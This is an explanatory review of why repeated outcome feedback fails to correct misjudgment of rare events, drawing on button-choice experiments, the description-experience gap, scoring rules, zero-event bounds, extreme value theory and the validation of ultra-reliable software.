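# Why repeated outcome feedback fails to eliminate systematic misjudgment of rare outcomes

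## Outcome feedback, rare outcomes and what counts as misjudging them

Outcome feedback is information about what happened after someone made a judgment or a choice. A weather forecaster gets it when it rains or stays dry, a bettor when the race ends, and the developer of an AI system when a user reports a harmful reply. Such feedback corrects many errors, but it does much less for judgments about rare outcomes, which people can continue to misjudge after seeing hundreds or thousands of results. Psychologists, statisticians, economists and computer scientists have all studied the problem, but they do not always define a rare event, or an error about one, in the same way.

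In *The coexistence of overestimation and underweighting of rare events* (Barron and Yechiam, 2009), forty students chose between two unmarked buttons for 400 rounds. In the version with losses, one button always lost 1.3 points. The other usually lost 1 point, but on 15 per cent of rounds it lost 3. After every press the screen showed what both buttons had produced. The average loss was the same for both (0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × 3 = 1.3), so a student who cared only about points had no reason to favour either. Across this version and a matching one with gains, the students chose the risky button about 80 per cent of the time. Yet when asked for the chance of its bad result on the next round, they answered 22 per cent on average, which is too high. Even with feedback after every round, they gave the rare result too little weight in their choices while overestimating how often it occurred.

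### Feedback, exposure and rarity

Researchers define outcome feedback differently. In *Outcome feedback reduces over-forecasting of inflation and overconfidence in forecasts*, Niu and Harvey (2022) gave it by showing people the actual inflation figure next to their forecast. They distinguish it from performance feedback, which tells people whether they were right or wrong. In *When feedback is ignored*, a study of security analysts, Jacoby, Mazursky and colleagues (1984) use outcome feedback to mean information about how accurate a response was, and "cognitive" feedback to mean information about the reasons. The simplest definition suits rare outcomes best. Outcome feedback is information about what happened, without an explanation of why or a statement of the true probability. The missing probability matters. The students at the buttons saw hundreds of results but were never shown the figure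 of 15 per cent.

Exposure is the number of occasions on which the outcome could have occurred, such as button presses, miles driven or messages answered. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, give the example of a childhood vaccine after which about 1 child in 14,000 has a seizure. Parents can read that figure on a website, and doctors can also draw on experience with their own patients. A doctor who has given the vaccine 2,000 times has roughly an 87 per cent chance of never having seen a seizure follow it. That record is consistent with the website's figure because 2,000 vaccinations is a small exposure for an event this rare.

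A rare outcome is one with a small probability per trial, and the cut-off is a matter of convention. Hertwig and colleagues counted any outcome with a probability of 0.20 or less as rare and admitted that this limit was somewhat arbitrary. A high cut-off is practical in the laboratory because an outcome with a probability of 15 per cent occurs about 60 times in 400 rounds, while one with a probability of 1 in 10,000 would most likely never occur. Outside the laboratory, the outcomes that worry people usually have a probability below 5 per cent per trial, and often far below, so findings about 15 per cent events may not apply to them.

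### Calibration and two ways of keeping score

A single outcome can rarely show that a probability was wrong. If a forecaster gives an event a 2 per cent chance and it happens, the forecast may still have been right, since about two in a hundred such events should happen. One remedy is to group many forecasts and check their calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies.

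In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), the meteorologist Glenn Brier compared 85 forecasts of rain with what happened. Rain fell on only half the occasions when the stated chance was 80 per cent or more, and on 7 per cent of those when it was below 20 per cent. The second figure is within the forecast range, but a range that wide mixes forecasts of 2 per cent with forecasts of 18 per cent, so it cannot show whether rain followed 2 per cent of the 2 per cent forecasts. Good calibration also doesn't show that a forecaster can distinguish wet days from dry ones, since someone who states the long-run average every day will be well calibrated.

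Scoring rules grade each forecast separately and then average the grades. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *y*, which is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not:

(*p* − *y*)²

Lower scores are better. A forecast of 2 per cent scores 0.02² = 0.0004 if nothing happens and 0.98² = 0.9604 if the event occurs. Published scores are not all calculated this way. Brier added the squared errors for the event and for its absence, which doubles every score and makes 2 the worst possible. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) keeps the doubling but reverses the sign, so higher scores are better.

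The log score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. A 2 per cent forecast scores ln 0.98 = −0.020 if the event does not occur and ln 0.02 = −3.912 if it does. A perfect score is zero, and more negative scores are worse. Some statisticians, including Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, reverse the sign and treat the score as a penalty.

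Both scores are "strictly proper", which means that forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they really believe, and only by doing so. For the Brier score a line of algebra shows why. If the true probability is *q*, the expected score is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)²

The first term on the right is the penalty due to chance, which no forecaster can avoid. The second is the penalty for misjudgment, which is zero only when *p* equals *q*. This second penalty is also tiny for rare outcomes. Saying "never" about an event with a true probability of 2 per cent adds a penalty of 0.0004 per forecast. The table compares four forecasts of such an event.

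| Stated probability | Brier score if the event occurs | Average Brier score | Log score if the event occurs | Average log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0000 | 0.0200 | −∞ | −∞ |
| 0.1 per cent | 0.9980 | 0.0200 | −6.908 | −0.139 |
| 2 per cent | 0.9604 | 0.0196 | −3.912 | −0.098 |
| 10 per cent | 0.8100 | 0.0260 | −2.303 | −0.149 |

The honest forecast of 2 per cent has the best expected score under both rules, but they rank the other forecasts differently. Zero scores better than 10 per cent under the Brier score, but no forecast scores worse than zero under the log score. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, so the score has to be chosen to suit the forecasts' use. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) recommends the log score where the difference between very low and extremely low probabilities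 matters. It often matters for rare harms, since a one in fifty chance and a one in a thousand chance call for different precautions. However, a single occurrence of the event can dominate the average log score, and one forecast of zero that proves wrong makes the average infinitely bad, however long the record.

### A wrong probability and a wrong choice

Scores of this kind assess only the probabilities people state, so they miss the students' other error, which was in their choices. Overestimation means stating a probability higher than the true one, as the students did with their 22 per cent. Underweighting means choosing as if a rare outcome were less likely than it is, whatever probability one states. At 22 per cent, the risky button would have lost 1.44 points a round on average, against a sure loss of 1.3 for the alternative, so anyone who acted on that estimate should have avoided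 it. Half of the forty students overestimated the rare result and still chose as if they underweighted it.

Researchers infer the weight people give a rare outcome from their choices, following prospect theory, an influential account of choice under risk, as Hertwig and colleagues explain. Underweighting is therefore a claim that people behave "as if" they gave rare outcomes too little weight, and other processes could produce the same choices. Szollosi, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Simultaneous Underweighting and Overestimation of Rare Events*, reproduced the button result and proposed one such process. Most of their participants seemed to be guessing when the next big loss would come, and chose the risky button on the rounds when they didn't expect one, which was most rounds. On this interpretation, their choices were reasonably consistent with their beliefs, but they were wrong about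 how the machine worked. The matter is not settled, since studies of overall choice rates and studies of individual decisions have favoured different explanations, as Erev, Cohen and Yakobi (2022) report in *On the descriptive value of the reliance on small-samples assumption*.

The direction of the error also varies. Bettors tend to overpay for longshots, while people who learn from experience often act as if rare losses will not happen. In one problem, Hertwig and colleagues offered a choice between a 2.5 per cent chance of winning 32 points and a 25 per cent chance of winning 3 points, which is worth slightly less on average. Of the people who read a description of the two options, 64 per cent chose the long shot, compared with 12 per cent of those who had to learn about the options by drawing samples. *The J/DM Separation Paradox and the Reliance on the Small Samples Hypothesis* (2023)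 attributes part of such differences to the fact that merely mentioning a rare event, in a description or a request for an estimate, raises its apparent weight. There is good evidence both that people exaggerate rare events and that they ignore them, but neither claim is much use unless it specifies how people encountered the event and what they had to do about it.

### Why feedback ought to work, and five ways it fails

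Outcome feedback can reduce bias. In the first of Niu and Harvey's experiments, people who saw the true figure after each of ten inflation forecasts overshot by 0.20 percentage points on average, compared with 0.39 for people who got no feedback. This improvement lasted after the feedback stopped, but it did not grow as feedback accumulated. The forecasts also became more erratic, so total error did not fall.

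Those forecasters had a large advantage over anyone who judges a rare event, because each result was a number on the same scale as the forecast and showed both the direction and the size of the error. The result of a rare-event forecast is a yes or a no, and nearly always a no. Suppose that the true probability is 2 per cent and someone forecasts exactly that. In 98 trials out of 100 the event does not occur, and each of those results favours a slightly lower forecast. In the other two it occurs, and each result favours a much higher one. Under the Brier score these opposing effects cancel exactly at the true probability, since 98 × 0.02 = 2 × 0.98, but only for a learner who weighs the whole run. Someone who looks back over only the last ten trials will find no events about 82 per cent of the time.

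In theory, experience should cure misjudgment in a learner who weighs all the outcomes. If the probability is fixed and the trials are independent, the law of large numbers guarantees that the observed frequency converges to the probability as trials accumulate. Brier showed that the best constant forecast for any series is the frequency of the event in that series. If it rains on three days out of ten, for example, the best constant forecast is 30 per cent. A learner who keeps adjusting a single forecast to improve its average score will therefore arrive at the observed frequency, and in the long run at the true probability.

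The argument depends on several demanding conditions. The probability must stay constant, and there must be enough trials for an event that rare. The learner must see the outcomes, and its own actions must neither hide nor cause them. It must also consult the whole record and have some reason to make the effort.

Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, reached a similar list. One came from a school sceptical of expert intuition and the other from a school that admired it, but they agreed that skill develops only where the environment is regular enough to offer valid cues and people have an adequate opportunity to learn them. A profession can meet these conditions for one task and not for another. Weather forecasters, for example, do better with routine temperature and rainfall than with hail. Kahneman and Klein also retell the story of an early twentieth-century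 physician whose hunches about which patients were about to develop typhoid kept proving correct. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues without washing his hands, and so was spreading the disease himself.

With rare outcomes, the conditions fail in five main ways:

1. Too few events: for an outcome this rare the exposure is so small that the record fits many different probabilities.
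2. Feedback cut off by choice: a learner who avoids an option after one bad result never sees what the option would have done next.
3. A record not used: the results are available, and the learner may even remember them, but judgment follows something else, such as the last few trials.
4. Errors too cheap to correct: the misjudgment costs so little, in money or in score, that the learner has no reason to mend it.
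5. A changing world: the probability shifts before the record is long enough to pin it down.

Several of these usually operate together, so records from ordinary life are hard to interpret. The button experiment excludes some of them by design. The bad result came up dozens of times, the screen showed it whichever button the student had pressed, and its probability never changed. The remaining explanations are that the students used the record badly and that their error did them little harm, since the risky button had the same average loss as the other. Forgetting does not seem to have been the main problem. In two of their experiments, Szollosi and colleagues showed each participant 18 rare outcomes, and at the end the participants recalled about 15 on average. Yet most of them had acted as if they could predict when a machine with fixed odds would next produce a bad result.

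## How much a record of outcomes can say about a rare event

The students who pressed the buttons had a fairly good record of outcomes and used it badly. But even an ideal statistician who saw every outcome, forgot none and weighted each correctly would have only a finite number of trials to work from, which is a severe limit when the event is rare.

### Precision depends on events, not trials

Take *n* independent trials, on each of which the event has the same probability *p*. The number of events has mean *np* and variance *np*(1 − *p*). The natural estimate of *p* is the observed frequency, and its standard error, the typical size of its chance deviation from *p*, is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For a probability of 1 in 1,000 and a record of 1,000 trials, the standard error is about 0.001. That looks small, but it is as large as the probability itself. The more useful measure is the error relative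 to *p*:

relative standard error = √((1 − *p*)/(*np*)) ≈ 1/√(*np*)

The approximation holds when *p* is small. Since *np* is the expected number of events, precision depends on how many events the record is likely to contain. A relative error of 10 per cent requires about 100 events. That takes about 100,000 trials for an event with a probability of 1 in 1,000, and about 1.4 million children for the vaccine seizures in the previous section, which have a probability of 1 in 14,000. For a fair coin, the exact formula gives 100 tosses for the same relative error. Halving the error requires four times as many trials.

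### Records with no events

When the exposure is small, the most likely result is no event at all. The observed frequency is then zero, which is a poor estimate for anything that can happen. The statistician can still ask how large *p* could be before a clean record became surprising. The chance of *n* trials without an event is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent and taking logarithms gives

*n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

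For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so after *n* trials without an event, the 95 per cent upper bound on its probability is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true probability were above the bound, *n* trials would pass without an event less than 5 per cent of the time.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons when some were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or complications. By this rule, 300 uneventful operations exclude a complication rate above 1 per cent, but they do not exclude a lower one. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, discuss a new contrast agent, a substance that radiologists give to patients before a scan. It has caused no serious reactions in 167 patients, while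 the established agent causes them in about 15 of every 10,000. The rule puts the upper bound on the new agent's risk at 3/167, or 1.8 per cent, which is twelve times the old agent's risk. If the new agent were as dangerous as the old one, the chance of no reactions in 167 patients would still be 78 per cent. The record therefore gives almost no indication of which agent is safer.

A single event also increases the number of trials needed to reach a given bound. Reaching a bound of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials if no event occurs and about 4,700 if one does.

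### Telling a probability from its double

In practice, the question is often which of two estimates is right. Suppose a failure rate is really 1 per cent and a critic thinks it is 2 per cent. A trial without a failure is only about 1.01 times as likely at the lower rate (0.99/0.98). A failure is twice as likely at the higher rate, so one failure cancels the evidence from about 68 trials without one.

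Factors multiply, so their logarithms add, and the statistician can work out the average evidence per trial. When *p* is the true probability and *q* the rival, this average is the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

*D*(*p*‖*q*) = *p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*))

It is also the average gap in log score between a forecaster who states *p* and one who states *q*. For 1 per cent against 2 per cent, the two terms are −0.00693 and 0.01005, which sum to 0.00312 per trial. Odds of 20 to 1 correspond to ln 20, or about 3.00, and dividing this by 0.00312 gives 960 trials. The table repeats the calculation for a common event and a much rarer one.

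| True probability | Rival | Trials for 10 per cent relative error | Trials for expected evidence of 20 to 1 | Events expected in those trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 per cent | 50 per cent | 300 | 23 | 6 |
| 1 per cent | 2 per cent | 9,900 | 960 | 10 |
| 0.01 per cent | 0.02 per cent | 1,000,000 | 98,000 | 10 |

When *p* is small, its divergence from a rival estimate of 2*p* is close to *p*(1 − ln 2), or 0.31*p*. The number of trials needed to tell the two apart therefore grows in proportion to 1/*p*, and the expected number of events stays at about ten. Individual records vary around these averages. About one in ten records of 960 trials will contain 14 or more failures and so favour the critic's wrong figure.

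### The influence of prior beliefs

A statistician who wants a single probability from a sparse record has to bring something to it. In the Bayesian approach that is a prior distribution, which spreads belief over the possible values of *p* before the data arrive. Bayes' rule then combines it with the data to give a posterior distribution. The usual choice for yes-or-no events is the beta distribution, with two parameters *a* and *b*. It behaves like an earlier record of *a* events in *a* + *b* trials. After *r* events in *n* new trials, the posterior mean is

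(*a* + *r*)/(*a* + *b* + *n*)

Statisticians have proposed several priors to express ignorance. The uniform prior sets *a* and *b* to 1, and the Jeffreys prior sets both to one half. After 1,000 trials without an event, the uniform prior gives a mean of 1/1,002, or about 1 in 1,000, and the Jeffreys prior gives 0.5/1,001, or about 1 in 2,000. More trials without an event lower both estimates, but the first stays about twice the second because the uniform prior adds one imaginary event and the Jeffreys prior adds half of one. The choice of prior matters less as real events accumulate. After 100 events in 100,000 trials, the means are 0.001010 and 0.001005, which differ by about half of one per cent.

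Both priors also put half their weight on probabilities above 50 per cent, which is absurd for a drug reaction. Winkler and colleagues therefore recommend a prior that reflects what people know. For the new contrast agent, they set the prior mean at the old risk of 0.15 per cent and allowed a 5 per cent chance that the new risk was more than five times as high. After none of the 167 patients had a reaction, the posterior mean was 0.022 per cent, about a seventh of the old risk. That is a bold conclusion, because there would probably have been no reactions among 167 patients even at the old risk. The result depends on the shape of the prior, which puts most of its weight very close to zero, so a reader who doubts the prior has little reason to accept the result.

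A high estimate of a test's false-positive rate makes illness look less likely after a positive result, so an upper bound is not always the cautious choice. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The disorder affected about 1 child in 250,000. How worried her parents should be depended on the test's false-positive rate, and nobody had yet seen a false positive. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/13,000 for that rate, which implies a less than 2 per cent chance that she had the disorder. Using the observed rate of zero instead makes the disorder certain. With a prior based on expert advice, Winkler and colleagues estimated the chance at about 5 per cent.

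### Losses that differ in size

A record of outcomes can give a badly wrong estimate of the average loss when rare events cause most of the harm. Suppose an activity causes a loss of 1 with probability 1 in 100 and a loss of 10,000 with probability 1 in 100,000. The expected loss per trial is 0.01 from the small losses and 0.1 from the large ones, so the large ones make up 91 per cent of the expected harm. Yet about 99 per cent of records of 1,000 trials contain no large loss, and the average loss in those records is about 0.01, one eleventh of the true figure. In the remaining 1 per cent, the average is about 10, some ninety times too high.

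Real losses usually come in many sizes, and the problem is worst when their distribution has a fat tail, meaning that very large values are much more common than under a normal distribution. One example is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance of exceeding a large value *x* falls in proportion to *x*^(−α). If the exponent α is 3, a loss is one-eighth as likely to exceed 2*x* as to exceed *x*. In *How Much Data Do You Need?*, Taleb (2018) calculated how many observations it takes for an average to become as stable as the average of 30 normally distributed ones. It takes 543 for a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 3, and more than a billion extra observations when the exponent is near 1.14, which corresponds to the "80/20" rule. The law of large numbers still holds for losses like these, but the average converges too slowly for the law to be useful in practice.

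### Extrapolating beyond the record

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a record, offers a way to estimate events bigger than any yet seen. Its central result concerns maxima over blocks of time, such as the wettest day of each year. As the blocks get longer, the distribution of suitably scaled maxima approaches a member of one family under fairly general conditions, whatever the distribution of ordinary days looks like:

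*G*(*z*) = exp{−[1 + ξ(*z* − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ)}

Here *G*(*z*) is the probability that the year's maximum does not exceed *z*, μ sets the location, σ sets the spread, and ξ sets the shape of the tail. A negative ξ implies an upper limit, zero gives the Gumbel distribution, which has a fairly thin tail, and a positive ξ gives a fat tail. The statistician fits the three parameters to the observed maxima, then calculates probabilities for levels higher than any observed. Researchers now use related methods for rare behaviours of language models.

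This extrapolation depends on several assumptions. The process must stay the same, or the model must include its changes. Extremes on different days must not depend on one another too strongly, and the blocks must be long enough for the limiting formula to be a good approximation. The fitted shape must also hold where there are no data, which we cannot confirm from the record alone.

On 15 December 1999 more than 410 millimetres of rain fell at Maiquetía airport in Venezuela, almost three times the previous daily record. The floods and landslides killed an estimated 30,000 people. A Gumbel model fitted to the annual maxima from before 1999 implied that so much rain should fall about once in 17 million years (Sisson, Pericchi and Coles, 2005, *A case for a reassessment of the risks of extreme hydrological hazards*). Coles and Pericchi (2003), in *Anticipating catastrophes through extreme value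 modelling*, reanalysed the earlier data with a model that allowed a fat tail, used daily readings as well as annual maxima, separated the seasons and took account of uncertainty in the parameters. Their model gave such a day a probability of about one in three over 50 years, or roughly once in 120 years. The earlier record was therefore compatible with a far higher risk than the first model implied. However, Coles and Pericchi chose these refinements after the disaster, so their result does not prove that a forecaster in 1998 would have reached the same figure.

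The choice of tail matters as much in another of Sisson and colleagues' cases, the inflow to Lake Managua in Nicaragua from Hurricane Mitch in 1998. Under the Gumbel model, an inflow of that size would occur once in about 820,000 years. Fitting the full family by the same method gave 916 years, and a Bayesian version that allowed for uncertain parameters gave 311. Some sixty years of data gave an estimate for ξ of 0.21 with a standard error of 0.11, so the shape of the tail was still poorly known.

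Even a suitable model needs a long record to estimate rare extremes reliably. *Estimating changes in temperature extremes from millennial scale climate simulations* (2015) compared estimates from 20-year and 50-year stretches of simulated climate with results from the full thousand-year simulations. The short-stretch estimates were right on average but varied widely, especially for very rare extremes. Because a real region has only one such stretch of data, its estimate could be far from the right value.

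### Testing software that must almost never fail

Engineers ran into these limits when they began using software to control aircraft. A common requirement for civil airliners was fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. A requirement this strict is reasonable because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flies so many hours that, even at this rate, it would have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

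Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what a perfect test record could prove. They assumed a constant failure rate and an observer with no prior knowledge of it. After *t*₀ hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another *t* hours is then

*t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*)

When *t* equals *t*₀, this probability is one half, so a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000. To have an even chance of running for another billion hours, a program would first have to run for a billion hours without failing, which is about 114,000 years.

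Butler and Finelli (1991) reached the same conclusion by a different calculation in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Testing one copy would take 1.14 million years on average to produce the first failure, and testing ten thousand copies at once would still take 114 years. An estimate of the failure rate based on that one failure would also be very poor, since by the formula above its relative error is about 100 per cent.

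Redundancy can make failures rarer, but how much rarer depends on whether the failures are independent. If three teams write separate versions of a program, each version fails on one run in a million, and the failures are independent, two versions will fail on the same run only about three times in a trillion. Butler and Finelli pointed out that confirming independence at this level means measuring how often versions fail together, which takes as much testing as before. Littlewood and Strigini cite several experiments in which separate versions improved reliability by much less than independence would imply, partly because an input that is hard for one program tends to be hard for another.

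### Combining tests with evidence about design

Some evidence about a safety system may be available before it runs, such as a simple design, proofs that parts of it are correct or the use of methods that worked before. Littlewood and Strigini accepted that such evidence should count, but thought it would seldom be enough to support a claim of very high reliability. If a development method has succeeded on all of ten earlier projects, an observer who began with no opinion should give it an 11/12 chance of succeeding on the next. The remaining 8 per cent chance of failure is far too high to support a claim of one failure in a billion hours.

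Conservative Bayesian inference is a more careful way to combine the two kinds of evidence. The assessor states only those beliefs that the design evidence supports, such as a 70 per cent chance that the software has no faults at all. Many prior distributions fit so brief a statement, and the method uses whichever gives the least favourable answer. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, apply it to the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor, with a target of less than one failure in 10,000 demands. If the software does have faults, the least favourable assumption is that its failure probability sits right at the target. For independent tests, the assessor's confidence after *n* demands without a failure is then

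0.7/(0.7 + 0.3 × 0.9999ⁿ)

Confidence rises from 70 per cent to 86 per cent after 10,000 failure-free demands and reaches 95 per cent after about 21,000. The rule of three, which uses no design evidence, requires 30,000 for 95 per cent confidence. This reduction in testing is useful, but it does not extend to much stricter targets. If the target were one failure in a billion demands, 21,000 failure-free tests would leave confidence at 70 per cent to several decimal places, and nearly all of the assurance would come from the prior judgment.

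A more cautious prior also requires more testing. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, compared an assessor who adopts the whole uniform prior with one who commits only to the weight it gives to three broad ranges. To be 99 per cent sure that the next 46 demands will succeed, the assessor with the full prior needs 4,602 demands without a failure, while the more cautious one needs between about 39,000 and 47,000, depending on where the ranges begin and end. Most of the uniform prior's apparent efficiency therefore came from details for which the assessor might have had no evidence. Salako and Muhammad acknowledge that for extremely high reliability, even the conservative method needs prior assumptions that strongly influence the answer.

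Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, revisited the problem after twenty years. They objected to colleagues attributing a fixed numerical limit to them, since the limit depends on the system and the available evidence. By then, cheap computing had made very long simulated tests possible. But a simulated test is only as good as the procedure for checking whether each output is correct, and in a very long test an undetected error in that procedure may matter more than the number of runs.

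### Dependent trials and changing probabilities

A record of outcomes contains less information than these calculations suggest when trials resemble one another. If trials come in batches of *m* and any two in a batch have a correlation of ρ, then *n* trials carry about as much information as *n*/(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ) independent ones. For batches of 100 and a correlation of 0.1, a record of 100,000 trials is equivalent to about 9,200 independent trials. At a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, this raises the relative error of the estimate from 10 to 33 per cent. A correlation of 0.1 is easy to overlook, but for a rare failure it means that once one trial in a batch has failed, each of the others has about a 10 per cent chance of failing too. Clustering also contributed to the Venezuelan failure, where *A case study of a "Dragon-King"* attributes the standard models' poor performance partly to the way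 they treated runs of extreme days.

When an assessor doubts that tests are independent, a longer run of successes can reduce confidence in the software. Salako and Zhao allowed for a small prior chance that successive tests tend to share the same result, perhaps because the test cases are all easy or the checking procedure misses failures. In one example, the assessor began 75 per cent confident that the software failed no more than once in 100,000 demands. As clean tests accumulated, confidence that it met the looser target of one in 10,000 first rose and then fell. Software with even a tiny failure probability should eventually fail in an independent series, so a long enough run of successes suggests that the tests are not independent. A few isolated failures would count against that explanation, and in some cases they leave the assessor more confident than a perfect record would. These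 are worst-case results, and an assessor with good evidence that the tests are independent need not accept them. If the software might have no faults, confidence does not fall this way but levels off below certainty.

A record is also less informative when the probability changes, because old trials become less relevant. Suppose that an event has a probability of 1 in 1,000, that there are 1,000 trials a month, and that the probability rises by 5 per cent a month. At the initial rate, it would take 100 months to collect the 100 events needed for 10 per cent precision. By then the probability would be more than a hundred times its original value. Averaging over only recent months excludes more of the outdated data but leaves fewer events. The best compromise is a window of about nine months, which still has a typical error of around 40 per cent. Correcting for the trend would help, but the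 statistician would first have to estimate it from about one event a month.

Forecasters can also get more data by defining the event more broadly. Goodwin and Wright, in *The limits of forecasting methods in anticipating rare events*, note that the number of terrorist attacks of all kinds in a year is easier to predict than the number of terrorist kidnappings in a week. But the resulting forecast is less specific, and the data still come entirely from the past.

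Software developers often change the probability of failure by repairing each fault that a test reveals. The repaired program is no longer quite the one that produced the record. In one set of test data that Littlewood and Strigini examined, the average time between failures rose from 289 to 1,054 as repairs accumulated, while the total testing time grew from about 6,400 to 74,000. The faults that caused frequent failures had surfaced first, so later faults took longer to find and repairing them brought less improvement. A repair can also introduce a new fault that is worse than the old one. Littlewood and Strigini think the only direct way to check is to run the new version for a long time without a failure.

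## Laboratory experiments on choice and judgment with repeated feedback

The button experiment showed that people can misjudge a rare outcome even with a good record of it. Related experiments vary how people gather evidence, which helps show how much of the error comes from seeing too few examples and how much from using them poorly.

Most of these experiments use what *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* calls a "computerized money machine", two buttons on a screen that each pay out from a set of outcomes unknown to the participant in advance. In the free-sampling design, participants press either button as often as they like without gaining or losing money, then make one choice for real money. In the repeated-choice design, every press gives information and also counts towards the participant's payment. With partial feedback, the screen shows only the result of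 the chosen button, while with full feedback it also shows what the other button would have paid.

The designs allow different errors. Free samplers may stop before they have seen the rare outcome. People with partial feedback may abandon a button after a bad result and so learn nothing more about it, which is called the hot stove effect. Full feedback over many rounds prevents both problems, so it gives the clearest test of how people use a long and complete record of outcomes.

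### The description-experience gap

Researchers usually compare the choices people make after experience with those other people make after reading the payoffs and probabilities. The difference is called the description-experience gap. In 2003 Greg Barron and Ido Erev reported repeated-choice experiments with partial feedback, in which people pressed buttons 200 or 400 times. Hertwig and colleagues then gave six of the problems to 100 students at the Technion in Haifa. Half the students read a description of each problem they faced, and the other half sampled outcomes freely.

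The table shows the percentage of risky choices. Each risky option pays or costs the stated amount with the stated probability, and otherwise nothing. The repeated-choice figures come from Barron and Yechiam and from Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*.

| Safe option | Risky option | After a description | After free sampling | Over repeated choices |
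|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win 3 | Win 4, 80 per cent | 36 | 88 | 63 |
| Lose 3 | Lose 4, 80 per cent | 72 | 44 | 40 |
| Win 3 | Win 32, 10 per cent | 48 | 20 | 28 |
| Lose 3 | Lose 32, 10 per cent | 36 | 72 | 60 |
| Win 9 | Win 10, 90 per cent | – | – | 56 |
| Lose 9 | Lose 10, 90 per cent | – | – | 37 |

People who learned from experience mostly turned down a 10 per cent chance of winning 32 points but accepted a 10 per cent chance of losing 32. In both cases they chose as if the 32-point outcome were less likely than it was, so neither a general taste for risk nor a general dislike of it explains the results. In the other four problems, the rare outcome is zero. Someone who neglects it will prefer a chance of winning 10 points to a sure 9, and a sure loss of 9 to a chance of losing 10, and most choices followed this pattern. Across the six problems that Hertwig and colleagues used, the choices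 of people who sampled the options freely differed from those of people who read descriptions of them by 36 percentage points on average.

Many people read a description before they receive feedback. According to Erev, in *On the description-experience gap, and human reaction to dynamic systems*, they are at first oversensitive to a rare outcome in the description. Feedback then reverses this bias, and most come to behave as if they believe that "it won't happen to me".

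Later experiments found a smaller gap. Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, collected 80 sets of free-sampling data, in which 4,400 people made about 45,000 choices. The average gap was 9.7 percentage points when measured by how often people chose the option that looks better if one underweights the rarest outcome. It was 13.4 points when measured by how often prospect theory, with its usual overweighting of rare outcomes, predicted the choice correctly.

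These averages combine problems that included a sure option with problems in which both options were risky. With a sure option, the gap was about 20 points, and it grew as the rare outcome became rarer. When both options were risky, the gap nearly disappeared on the first measure and shrank considerably on the second. Most of the studies used a sure option, but two large ones did not, so only 28 per cent of the choices in the analysis involved one. The evidence for the gap is therefore strongest for choices between a sure option and a gamble.

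Some critics doubted that experience itself explained much of the gap. *Information asymmetry in decision from description versus decision from experience* points out that most of the early evidence came from comparing one description design with slight variants of one sampling design. People in the two groups differed in what they knew as well as how they had learned it.

### How much of the gap is sampling error

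People who sample freely do know less. In the experiment by Hertwig and colleagues, students drew a median of 15 times per problem, about seven times from each button. When one button offered a 10 per cent chance of 32 points, 18 of the 25 students who sampled it never saw the prize.

A small sample is also more likely to under-represent a rare outcome than to over-represent it. Imagine that 1,000 people each press a button 20 times, and each press has a 10 per cent chance of producing the rare outcome. The expected number of rare outcomes is two per person. About 285 people will see exactly two, 392 will see one or none, and 323 will see three or more. The average is still two because a few people see many more. In the experiment, 78 per cent of samples contained the rare outcome less often than its probability implied. Students who had drawn such a sample chose the option with a rare prize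 23 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent for the other students.

Wulff and colleagues found much the same across the whole literature. The median sample was 20 draws, and in 36 per cent of cases people chose without having seen every possible outcome. They concluded that sampling error was the largest cause of the gap. But even when the frequency a person had seen was within a tenth of the true probability, a gap remained in five of the six problems with enough data. In experiments that reduced or removed sampling error, for example by making everyone draw 100 times, the gap averaged 14.8 points and ranged from 3.5 to 26.1.

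Barron and Ursino removed sampling error by having students in Boston draw every ball from two boxes of 100, one at a time, with pencil and paper for keeping a tally. In one version, 10 balls in the first box were worth $40 each, and 90 balls in the second were worth a smaller amount, which they set for each student so that the two gambles seemed about equally attractive on paper. They then refilled the boxes and offered one draw for real money. Across this version and another with a 20 per cent chance of the larger prize, 38 per cent of the students who had emptied the boxes chose the long shot, compared with 56 per cent of those who had read a description. Barron and Ursino acknowledge that they set the smaller amount using described gambles, so it suited the students who read descriptions better than those who drew the balls. Even so, missing information cannot account for the difference.

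They also reanalysed the older repeated-choice data, keeping only the roughly half of participants who had seen the rare outcome about as often as its probability implied. In four of six problems the choices hardly changed. In the other two this group chose better, and the share of choices going to the 32-point long shot rose from 27 to 43 per cent. Partial feedback had evidently left some participants with too little evidence, but most choices in this group still went against the long shot.

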